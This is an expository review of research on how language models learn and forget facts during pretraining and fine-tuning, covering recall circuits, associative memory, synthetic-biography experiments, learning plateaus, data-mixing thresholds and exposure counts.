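# How language models acquire facts during pretraining and fine-tuning

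## Facts, training stages and how learning is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nobody enters facts into it by hand, and it has no database to look them up in. Yet a trained model given the words "George Washington was born in the year" will put most of its probability on 1732, so the information must be stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers study how facts get into the weights, and how later training can make a model lose them, mostly by controlling the training text and testing the model during training.

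In this research, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Paris, capital of, France). This definition excludes explanations and fits badly when a question has many right answers, such as "name a city in France". But it makes knowledge easy to test, because researchers can give the model the subject and relation and check whether it produces the answer.

Models read text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), the name Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. Measured in nats, the unit for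 natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 3.9 when p = 0.02. Training computes this loss on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. An exposure to a fact is one such update on text that contains the fact.

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, a model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to a pretrained model, using new documents. Fine-tuning is later and shorter, and usually consists of supervised training on questions with target answers. All three stages use the same kind of weight update, so a fine-tuning set meant to teach a style of answering can also add facts to the weights or damage facts already there.

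### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two sublayers to the vector. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately.

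The right continuation of the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". On the usual account, early attention layers first combine information from the tokens of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of the subject to the vector at that position, many of them irrelevant to the prompt. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position, where later attention layers use it to extract the one relevant attribute from the subject's vector.

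Most of the evidence comes from disabling parts of a model. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, using about 1,200 prompts for each. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. When they zeroed the early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words they could read off the subject's vector fell by about 88%; zeroing attention instead lowered it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention sublayer at the final position already had the answer as its top word.

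The last step does not describe the remaining third or so of prompts, and the sample included only prompts that the models answered correctly. Feed-forward layers are also not the only place where facts are stored. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) themselves mapped the subject to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes other heads that attend to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. These heads promote many answers of the right type at once, such as all the plausible cities, which explains why wrong cities appear among a model's top candidates.

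How a model recalls facts also depends on its architecture. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the usual pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in models built on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. One of their tests conflicted with the Qwen finding, because feeding corrupted activations through those attention layers barely changed the result. They concluded that this test did not suppress attention enough, so they zeroed its output instead, and the result supported the original finding. The pathway is best treated as a good description of some models and a first guess about the rest.

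### Feed-forward weights as an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of a key and a value. Here the key k is the vector for a subject and the value u is the vector for an answer. The simplest version, which goes back to Kohonen in 1972, keeps every pair in a single matrix:

W = Σᵢ uᵢkᵢᵀ

Each term uᵢkᵢᵀ is an outer product, a full matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of uᵢ times the b-th number of kᵢ. All the pairs lie on top of one another in the same weights. To look up the first subject, multiply W by its key. With two stored facts this gives

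Wk₁ = u₁(k₁·k₁) + u₂(k₂·k₁)

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the first part the signal and the second the noise. The noise depends entirely on k₂·k₁, the overlap between the keys.

Suppose the two facts are that Anna Berg was born in Oslo and Anna Borg in Lima. Let all vectors have length 1, and let the vectors for the two cities be at right angles. If the keys for the two names are also at right angles, looking up Anna Berg returns exactly the Oslo vector, and the scores are 1 for Oslo and 0 for Lima. But similar names may well have similar keys. If the keys overlap by 0.8, the lookup returns the Oslo vector plus 0.8 times the Lima vector. If we convert the scores to probabilities as a language model does, with these two cities as the only candidates, the probability of Oslo drops from 73% to 55%.

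Oslo still has the highest score. If the memory then stores a third person, Anna Burg, who is also from Lima and has the same 0.8 overlap with Anna Berg, Lima's score rises to 1.6. Through this effect, called interference, the memory gives the wrong answer for Anna Berg even though her pair is still in the sum.

Gradient training can produce this formula. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that when the loss is simply the negative of the right answer's score, a single training step on all the pairs yields exactly this sum of outer products.

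How many pairs the memory can hold depends on how exact the lookup must be. If it has to return the stored vector almost unchanged, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the number of pairs cannot much exceed d, the length of the keys. In a language model, the right answer only has to score higher than the others. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, by this criterion and with random keys and values, a d-by-d matrix can hold n pairs up to the point where d² = 2n ln n, for large d. With d = 1,000, that is tens of thousands of pairs instead of about a thousand. Beyond this limit, the right answer can still rank near the top without being first.

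A real feed-forward layer has two matrices with a non-linear step between them. The rows of one matrix act as keys and the rows of the other as values. In its simplest form, the non-linear step sets negative matches to zero, which removes some of the noise. The theory's assumption that keys are random is probably a larger departure from practice. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) reviews earlier analyses showing that correlations between token vectors and unequal token frequencies both affect interference, and both are common in natural text.

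### Knowing a fact, and two kinds of wrong answer

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, use an example to distinguish memorising from knowing. A model that can reproduce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a string, but it knows the fact if it can supply the answer in wordings that were not in its training data. Low loss on the training text is therefore weak evidence that a model knows a fact, so serious tests of factual learning use new wordings.

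Recall is producing the answer from the subject and the relation, as in "Where was Marie Curie born?" Recognition of a fact is judging correctly whether a proposed answer is right, as in "Was Marie Curie born in Warsaw?" Most studies measure only recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the two abilities and reports that they emerge at different points in training. The associative memory suggests one possible explanation. An overfull store can fail to rank the right answer first but still keep it near the top, perhaps high enough to tell it from a random wrong one. Scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. Recognition of a subject is a separate notion, an internal signal that the model has learned about the named person or thing, regardless of what it can say about them.

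The word hallucination refers to two different failures. Zucchet and colleagues use it for confident wrong answers about people who never appeared in training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers about facts that the model once recalled correctly but lost while learning new ones. A single wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what the model could answer before the further training. The remedies also differ, because training a model to admit ignorance does not protect the facts it already knows.

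### Synthetic biographies and the no-knowledge baseline

The most controlled way to study how models acquire facts is to train one from scratch on biographies of invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 people with unique names and six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They chose attribute values at random and wrote the biographies from sentence templates. Some versions of the data had one biography per person, while others had several, with different wordings and the sentences in shuffled order.

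Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses a dataset of biographies to show the difference between memorising facts and knowing them. A model pretrained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, then fine-tuned on questions, answered over 96% correctly. With only one biography per person, it answered 9.7% correctly.

Zucchet and colleagues adapted the method to measure knowledge continuously, without fine-tuning the model on questions at every checkpoint. They wrote 25 templates per attribute, in which the name and the kind of attribute always come before the answer, so predicting the answer tokens tests recall. For each person, the model trains on 20 of the templates and is tested on the other 5. Their attribute loss is the loss summed over all tokens of an answer, then averaged over the six attributes.

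An attribute loss is hard to interpret on its own because some questions have more possible answers than others. It is therefore compared with the no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach if it knows how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If 50 birthplaces are equally likely, the best such a model can do is give each a probability of 1/50, for a loss of −ln(1/50) = ln 50 = 3.9 nats. With unequal frequencies, the baseline is the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p. If half the population comes from one city and the rest is spread evenly over the other 49, the baseline falls to 2.6 nats.

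The actual dataset has 800 possible cities for each of two attributes (birthplace and current location), 500 companies, 200 universities, 100 majors and about 75,000 dates. The natural logarithm of the number of possible values, averaged over the six attributes, is about 6.8 nats.

A model whose loss is below the baseline must have learned something about individuals. A loss at the baseline is weaker evidence of ignorance, since confident right answers about some people and confident wrong ones about others can average to the same loss. In practice, the loss settles at the baseline early in training and stays on this plateau for a while before the model learns individual facts. Comparing the loss with the baseline also reveals the first kind of hallucination. If a model puts 90% on one of 50 equally likely cities for a person absent from its training data, and spreads the rest evenly, its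 expected loss is 6.1 nats, well above the 3.9 it would get by giving every city the same probability.

The method omits most of what makes real text difficult. No fact in the biographies follows from any other, and every answer is stated outright. The standard model in these experiments has 44 million weights outside its token vectors and is trained only on biographies. Zucchet and colleagues argue that earlier work found small models of this kind store facts in much the same way as large ones, which makes the mechanism more likely to carry over than the exact numbers.

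### Injected facts and open checkpoints

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of OLMo, an open model with public training data, at sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They kept the original data and optimiser settings but inserted short passages about fictional things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, into some batches. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

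After every training step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a target phrase in three kinds of test sentence. The first repeats a sentence from the training passage exactly, the second paraphrases it, and the third requires combining information from several sentences. Measuring log-probability detects changes far too small to alter the model's answers.

The design's strength is that the researchers know every exposure to the fact, in a model that is also learning everything else. But they chose the schedule, and ten exposures in a thousand steps is frequent for an obscure fact. GPT-4 also wrote the passages specifically for the experiment. There is no natural baseline for how a model without the knowledge would score on a phrase like "Zorgon's leadership", so the researchers measure the change from the model's own starting point.

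Neither design shows how a model learns real facts from text that nobody arranged for the purpose. To study that, researchers compare successive checkpoints of open models and look up what the model read in between. Simple text searches are unreliable for this, because a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that say "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) instead labelled the direct and indirect mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia. They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text and saved about 4,000 checkpoints.

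The study tests its models every 20,000 steps. A fact counts as learned if a model answers wrongly at one test and correctly at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happens. The tests miss any fact that a model learns and forgets between them. The study counts exposures to a fact as the number of text chunks that contain both the subject and the answer, even if a chunk doesn't state the relation between them. The models are also weak, scoring 7.4% on a benchmark made up largely of questions about obscure facts.

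The main limitation is that no one controlled how the model was exposed to each fact. Facts that appear often in Wikipedia differ from rare ones in many other ways, including how often the text names the subject explicitly. Gottesman and colleagues found that, at least among common facts, those the model answered correctly tended to have more explicit mentions. They suggest replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones in the training text to test whether the wording is the cause.

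## The plateau before a model learns individual facts

A model trained on synthetic biographies stays at the no-knowledge baseline for a long time before it learns anything about particular people. The main question about this plateau is what changes inside the model while the loss stays flat.

### Three phases

Zucchet and colleagues' standard model is an 8-layer transformer with 44 million weights. They train it for 16,000 steps on biographies of 64,000 invented people, who all appear equally often, and generate 128 new biographies for each step.

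At first, the model learns how common each answer is. It shifts probability from words that can't be a birthplace to the possible cities, and does the same for the other attributes. This phase is very short and brings the attribute loss down to the baseline. During the plateau that follows, the model gets almost no answers right. In the final phase, the loss drops below the baseline and accuracy climbs as the model learns which attributes belong to which person.

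The same three phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, the batch size or the model size (up to 400 million weights). They also appeared in a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, over populations from 4,000 to 256,000. Zucchet and colleagues considered two explanations. One, from optimisation, is that the weights may be near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat in every direction, though some directions eventually lead downhill. Training moves in proportion to the slope, so it takes a long time to leave.

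The other explanation is statistical. One biography saying that Anna Berg was born in Oslo gives a model no evidence that her next biography will name the same city. The model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that birthplaces stay fixed. Each person appears about once every 500 steps in the standard run, and about once every 2,000 steps with 256,000 people. The gap between biographies of the same person grows in proportion to the population, so Zucchet and colleagues took the near-linear growth as support for the statistical explanation.

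That support is weaker than it looks, because a person who appears less often in the data also contributes less to the average weight update. The slope leading away from a saddle point could therefore shrink as the population grows. An experiment that changed the model's attention but not the data provides more informative evidence.

### Attention patching

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau is the time a model needs to build the attention part of the recall circuit. This part gathers the name and later brings the right attribute to the position where the answer starts. If so, a model given already-trained attention should skip the plateau.

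An attention pattern is the set of weights, adding up to 1, that determines how much each position takes from every earlier one. The experiment transplants these patterns from one model to another:

1. The researchers trained a reference model in the normal way and saved checkpoints along the way, including one from before any training.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights.
3. At every training step, they ran the same biographies through one saved checkpoint and the new model side by side. In each layer, the checkpoint computed its attention pattern, and the new model used that pattern instead of its own.
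4. They updated only the new model and kept the checkpoint frozen.

The new model still had to learn everything else, including its token vectors, its feed-forward weights and the content that attention moves between token positions. The researchers repeated the procedure with each checkpoint and compared how well the new models learned.

The new model had no plateau when it used the reference model's attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally worked better than patterns from earlier ones, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints saved during the plateau. The reference model's attention was therefore getting better throughout the plateau, even though its loss did not improve.

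The improvement across the plateau must come from something more general than facts about individuals, because a checkpoint from the middle of the plateau has stored almost no such facts. A late checkpoint might pass on some facts through its attention, since it computes a separate pattern for each biography.

The earliest trained checkpoints, at steps 500 and 1,000, were an exception, with patterns clearly worse than those of the untrained model. At that point the reference model is learning which answers go with which kind of attribute, and this depends on words like "was born in" and not on the name. Direct measurements of attention showed that the position predicting the answer attended little to the name in this early period and steadily more during the plateau. The measurements covered only the first token of each answer, because a model can often complete the rest without knowing anything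 about the person. After "San", for example, "Francisco" is a good guess.

The attention pattern that combines the parts of a name appeared much earlier, within a few hundred steps. Zucchet and colleagues think this may be specific to their data, where recognising the name also helps the model predict which sentence comes next. So in these models, the slow part is learning to attend to the name when predicting the answer. The patching result is the main evidence for this. The attention measurements are weak evidence on their own, because they are correlational and don't capture what information the model gets from the position it attends to.

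The patching result also narrows down the statistical explanation. The patched model read about each person just as rarely as before, yet it learned without a plateau, so the plateau can't be the time needed to gather evidence about each person separately. The slow part is learning that the answer depends on the name, which holds for everyone. The evidence for this still comes from reading about the same people repeatedly, which would explain why the size of the population matters.

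### Why missing attention holds up the rest

Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters. It computes the error at the answer and sends it back along the connections that carried information forward. An error passing back through attention is multiplied by the attention weight, so little of it gets through when that weight is small.

Suppose the position that predicts Anna Berg's birthplace attends equally to 100 earlier tokens. The last token of her name then receives 1% of the error signal, and most of the rest goes to tokens unrelated to her birthplace. The feed-forward layers need the signal at her name because that is where they have to add "Oslo". If attention to the name rises to 50%, the signal there becomes 50 times stronger. The weak signal is a problem of credit assignment, or working out which part of a computation to adjust after an error. Zucchet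 and colleagues argue that this problem stalls the storage of facts until the attention circuit exists. The argument also applies to recurrent networks, which have to learn to carry the name forward to the answer.

Attention is also difficult to learn. Attending to the name reduces the loss only if the model gets useful information from it, and early in training it doesn't. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed this circular dependence in a toy model in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The input is a series of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model has to learn both the matrix and which vector to attend to.

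Let w measure how much of the matrix the model has learned, let s be the share of attention on the relevant vector, and let a be that vector's advantage in attention score over the others. Near the start of training, and for long inputs, the rates of learning are approximately

dw/dt = s/√d and da/dt = sw/√d

At the start, attention is uniform, so s = 1/T. Because w is 0, attention does not improve at first, and w grows very slowly, at a rate of 1/(T√d). As w grows, a begins to rise, which increases s and makes both w and a grow faster. The loss therefore hardly moves for a long time and then drops sharply. In simulations of the toy model, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so doubling the input length doubled the plateau.

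A two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task also had a plateau followed by a sharp drop, although the plateau's length depended on T and d in different proportions. The task involves a single rule and no stored facts, so we can't use it to predict how long the plateau in the biographies should last. But it shows that a plateau caused purely by optimisation can get longer as the data become more complex. A plateau that grows with the size of the population is therefore compatible with a saddle point, and the optimisation and statistical explanations may well describe the same process.

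### Answering from the relation alone

Nichani and colleagues proved that such a plateau occurs in a simplified transformer with one attention layer. They removed the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, and made all token vectors perpendicular to one another. Each input contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers.

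Training eventually brings the loss to zero, but when subjects far outnumber relations, the model at first responds only to the relation. The weights attached to relations grow, while those attached to subjects stay close to zero. At this stage, a model asked for the capital of France spreads its probability over the capitals of all the countries in the data.

In a test run with 4 relations and 8 possible answers for each, the loss started at ln 32 = 3.5 nats, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It plateaued at ln 8 = 2.1 nats, the value for guessing among the 8 answers that fit the relation, and then fell to zero. This plateau is at the no-knowledge baseline, as it was with the biographies.

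Frequency may explain this order. Each relation appeared in a quarter of the test run's inputs, while each of the 16 subjects appeared in only a sixteenth. Training therefore had four times as many chances to strengthen the weights for any one relation as for any one subject.

The proof requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations, and a large supply of irrelevant tokens. The test run would need 128 subjects but had only 16 and still plateaued, so the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in this case. The biographies, with six attributes and up to 75,000 possible answers, would require fewer than 19,000 subjects, and the standard run has 64,000. A model closer to real transformers, with softmax attention and random token vectors, showed the same intermediate stage.

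Nichani and colleagues call this stage hallucination because the model gives a plausible answer that is usually wrong. The word normally refers to confident errors, but a model on the plateau spreads its probability across possible answers according to how often each occurs. Zucchet and colleagues saw overconfident answers about unseen people only after the plateau had ended.

### Uneven data and a smaller starting population

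So far, everyone has appeared equally often in the biographies. In real text, a few people are mentioned far more often than the rest. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by ranking the population and making the probability of the person at rank i proportional to i^(−α). With α = 0, everyone is equally common, and larger values make the data more uneven. At α = 0.7, for example, the top 1% of 64,000 people account for about 23% of the biographies, and the rarest person appears about 31% as often as they would at α = 0.

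The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. This is consistent with the model building a shared circuit during the plateau. Attending back to the name works the same way for everyone, so a model can learn to do it from people who appear often in the data and then use it for the others. Above 0.8 the plateau got longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people who appeared very often.

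After the plateau, uneven data become a disadvantage, because the average loss over the whole population ends up depending on the rarest people, whom the model learns last. At α = 1, the rarest of 64,000 people appears 9% as often as with even data. The best value of α therefore depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. In the experiments, the best α was higher for larger populations and shorter training runs.

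The toy model gives a similar trade-off. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues put one fixed vector in the relevant position with probability p and a random vector otherwise. This divides the length of the plateau by about √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is 2.1 for d = 64 and p = 0.25. The model quickly learns the right output for the repeated vector. This is enough to draw attention to the right position, and the model then learns the remaining cases faster. In the long run, however, repetition slows learning, and too much of it leads to overfitting in more realistic models.

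If uneven data help during the plateau and even data help afterwards, it makes sense to switch from one to the other. Zucchet and colleagues trained models first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the best schedule they tried reached an accuracy of 94.9%.

Starting with a smaller population helped the model learn about people outside that group, so the result isn't explained just by the model concentrating on fewer people. To check this, the researchers trained another model on the same 83,000 people throughout. It answered 97.7% of the questions about them correctly, but that amounts to only 63.3% over the full 128,000. For the largest populations, the best settings were at the edge of the range they tested, so a longer first stage with more people might work even better.

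The same mechanism may partly explain why models in an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li learned more from a dataset of this kind when it included "celebrities", people with many more biographies than the rest. When Zucchet and colleagues gave some people extra biographies, the benefit was about as large as with the best values of α. They caution that celebrities may have helped more in the earlier study, where everyone else had a single fixed biography.

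### Thresholds when facts compete with web text

The models in the experiments above were trained only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies, r. Their models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights and used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open models.

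Accuracy changed abruptly with r. A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when r was 0.25 or lower, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 0.3. For a model with 410 million weights learning about 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from almost zero at r = 0.3 to 80% at r = 0.4. With r fixed, accuracy also jumped at a critical model size, from near zero in smaller models to more than 60% in models slightly above it. The test was fairly easy because it used the same sentence templates as the training text.

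A very long plateau would produce the same result, so Gu and colleagues tested whether more training would end it. At r = 0.2, the 70-million-weight model's accuracy was still close to zero after it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. Above r = 0.4, the number of steps this model needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/r, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower values, the number of steps grew exponentially or faster as r decreased.

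Their explanation is that a model with limited storage minimizes its total loss by using each bit where it reduces the loss most. The facts in the synthetic biographies are all equally common, so each bit used to store them reduces the loss by the same amount. With web text, each additional bit helps less, because the model stores the most common patterns first and then increasingly rare ones. A small model therefore does best by using all its storage for web text. A model benefits from storing the biographies only if it is large enough to have already stored the web patterns that reduce the loss more.

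In mathematical terms, let F(M) be the lowest loss on web text that a model with a capacity of M bits can reach, and let p be how often each fact comes up within the biographies. The best possible model stores no facts at all as long as

−F′(M) > rp/(1 − r)

The left side is the benefit of using one more bit for web text, and it shrinks as M grows. The right side is the benefit of using that bit for a fact, adjusted for the mixture proportions. A model can have enough capacity to hold every biography, and the best choice can still be to store none of them.

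If the loss on web text follows a power law in model size M, F(M) = C + A·M^(−β), the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to M^(−(1+β)). Gu and colleagues estimated β at 0.283 from this loss, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, they measured an exponent of 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

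The theory also implies that a model can learn more facts from less data. When the 410-million-weight model trained on all 1.28 million biographies, it had learned almost none of them by the time they had reduced its general ability too much. Training on a random quarter of the people raised accuracy to 23.5%, and training on 56.25% raised it to 39.8%. With 62.5%, each person came up too rarely and accuracy fell back to almost zero.

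This resembles the plateau in that accuracy stays near zero for a long time, the frequency of each fact matters, and a smaller population helps. But the plateau in the pure biography data ends with more training, and Zucchet and colleagues found that its length depended more on the data than on model size. In the mixed data, model size is decisive, and extra training barely helps below the threshold. The two explanations also predict different results when the rest of the population is brought back. If the model only lacks a circuit, it can learn about everyone once the circuit exists, as it did after training on a smaller starting population. If it lacks capacity, each fact becomes too rare again, and the model should stop storing these facts.

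The capacity theory describes the best state a model can reach, so it does not by itself explain why training time grows so steeply near the threshold. A missing attention circuit could cause some of the delay, and attention patching would be a good way to test this. If a model just below the threshold learned the biographies once it received finished attention patterns, a lack of capacity could not have been what prevented it from learning them before.

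### Does the plateau occur in natural text?

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that plateaus occur in natural text wherever forming a new circuit is the main obstacle to learning a task. Their results suggest that the uneven frequencies of real text should shorten the plateau for facts. But natural text often has many unrelated words between a name and the fact about it, and in the toy model longer inputs led to longer plateaus. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

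A plateau for one kind of fact would also be invisible in the overall training loss, which keeps falling as the model improves at other things, so researchers have to test specific abilities at successive checkpoints. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 91 small tasks. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, on each task.

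Models learned the tasks in a similar order, even when different organisations had trained them on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models first learned to copy and to work out who a pronoun refers to, then to change the case of letters and the forms of words. Tasks that depend on stored knowledge, such as translation, came later. Part of the agreement depends on using a fixed accuracy level to decide when a model has learned a task. Using a fraction of each model's own best score instead lowered the average correlation to about 0.5.

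Liu and colleagues suggest that a model passes the fixed level when it has formed a circuit for the task. They also tested whether models learn combined tasks, such as forming "running" from "run" and then capitalising it, after learning the component tasks. Models did so in 54 of 76 cases, and in 3 cases they learned the combined task before either component.

Learning to find the right words in the context before learning to retrieve facts is what one would expect if attention circuits form first, but it is weak evidence for a plateau. Only two of the tasks test facts about the world, the capitals and currencies of countries, and these are among the most common facts in any large body of text. The checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so a plateau could begin and end between two of them. The scoring is also too coarse, since answering "Madrid" for the capital of France scores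 zero, the same as answering with a random word. A proper test would use closely spaced checkpoints from early in pretraining and compare the loss on capitals with the no-knowledge baseline.

Some evidence for the frequency thresholds comes from real facts. Gu and colleagues tested finished models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata. They used monthly Wikipedia page views for each subject as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in web text. Within each family, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity fell roughly as a power law of model size, at a rate that differed between families. The tests did not track learning during training. Gu and colleagues expect abrupt thresholds to be harder to see in natural data, because different kinds of facts may have different thresholds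 and the average would look smooth.

Attention circuits also change during continued pretraining on new documents. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracks the attention heads that take part in recall. The share of "mover" heads, which carry subject information to the answer position, grows from almost nothing, while the share of heads that respond to the relation shrinks. Both shares level off after a clear turning point. This resembles the shift from relation to name in the biography models, although a change in the circuit's composition is not the same as a plateau in the loss.

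The plateau may also be largely absent from continued pretraining. When Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into OLMo's training, the probability of the right answer rose a little each time the model was trained on the fact, as we would expect if it already had a working recall circuit. Similarly, when Zucchet and colleagues trained a biography model on several groups of people in turn, it learned the later groups more easily, until the falling learning rate slowed it down.

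## How many exposures a fact needs, and in what wording

Once a model has a working recall circuit, each exposure to a fact makes the right answer a little more probable. The number of exposures needed before the model gives that answer ranges from fewer than 20 to more than 3,000 across experiments. Wording also matters, because a model can memorize a sentence and still fail to answer a question about it.

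### The gain from one exposure

When Chang and colleagues inserted invented passages into OLMo's training data, they measured the immediate gain from every exposure, which they call effectivity. Momentum complicates the measurement. The optimiser adjusts the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so one batch keeps influencing the updates for several steps. The researchers therefore took the highest log-probability that the model gave to the target phrase in the 50 steps after the exposure and subtracted the value from just before it:

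gain = ln p(peak) − ln p(before)

A gain of 0.1 nats makes the phrase about 11% more probable, and a gain of 0.7 nats doubles its probability. Using the peak overstates the gain somewhat. The log-probability fluctuates from step to step, so the highest of 50 values is usually above the starting value even if the passage had no effect. Comparisons between models are still fair if their log-probabilities fluctuate about equally.

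Of the 120 passages, 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, 40 appeared in ten different wordings, and 40 appeared only once. Each passage had five test sentences for each of three depths of learning: exact text, paraphrase and combined information. A passage of a few hundred words was in a batch with about 4 million tokens of ordinary text, yet the average log-probability jumped after each exposure and then gradually fell.

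The model's immediate gain was largest on the exact text, smaller on paraphrases and smallest on combinations of sentences. When the training passages varied in wording, the model gained almost as much on paraphrases as on the exact text. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains on all three, but the model lost those gains faster. By step 2,000, about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, identical and varied passages had led to similar overall improvements.

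Each exposure had a larger effect in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion, even when both used the same learning rate. The effect showed no upward trend with more pretraining, across checkpoints that had read 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an increase, but the effect still did not grow when the researchers retested the larger model with one constant rate for all three checkpoints.

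Chang and colleagues infer that more training data helps because the model encounters more facts, and each of them more often, not because it becomes quicker at learning them. This conclusion applies only after early training, since a model has probably formed its recall circuit by 170 billion tokens. Even at that point, the smaller model's log-probabilities fluctuated much more than at later checkpoints, which suggests that small models take longer to stabilize.

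### From small gains to a correct answer

The average gain in log-probability was roughly the same at each of the ten exposures, except for a larger gain at the first. This average excludes exposures that did not raise the log-probability. Adding a roughly constant amount to the log-probability multiplies the probability by a roughly constant factor, so an unlikely answer can become the most likely one fairly quickly.

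Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2% and its favourite wrong answer 30%. Let each exposure add 0.5 nats that last until the next one, and let all other answers shrink in proportion. After n exposures, the probability of the right answer is

p = 0.002 × e^(0.5n)

After five exposures, the probability of the right answer has grown twelvefold to 2.4%, but the wrong answer is still at 29% and the model's response has not changed. After nine exposures, the right answer is at 18% and the wrong answer at 25%. The tenth exposure raises the right answer to 30% and lowers the wrong answer to 21%, and the model now answers correctly.

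A test that checks only the model's answer would show no improvement for nine exposures, then a correct answer on the tenth. The number ten depends heavily on the assumptions. If the right answer starts at 2%, five exposures are enough. If the model retains only 0.2 nats from each exposure because the rest fades in between, it needs 24. The gains must eventually shrink, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

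Chang and colleagues propose that models come to produce facts through this kind of accumulation. Their evidence directly supports the small gains, but they did not check which answers their models generated, so the switch to a correct answer is only an inference.

### Exposures and storage capacity

In part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store when it sees every fact the same number of times. A birth city chosen from 200 equally likely options takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes 16 bits. Adding the university, major, employer and pronoun brings the total to 47.6 bits per person.

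A model rarely learns all of this perfectly, so the researchers subtracted the remaining loss on the answers, converted from nats to bits. A model at the no-knowledge baseline scores 0 bits for the attributes, and a model with zero loss scores all 47.6. The count also includes the names, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. For 100,000 people, this adds 10.6 bits per person and brings the total to 5.8 million bits.

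The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures per person, the fullest models stored about 2 bits of information per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, the fullest stored about 1 bit. A model would therefore need about 3 million weights to store the biographies of 100,000 people after 1,000 exposures, and about 6 million after 100.

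The figure of 1,000 exposures per fact is how many it takes to fill a model to its limit. A model with spare capacity can learn the same facts from far fewer, so extra weights can partly substitute for extra exposures.

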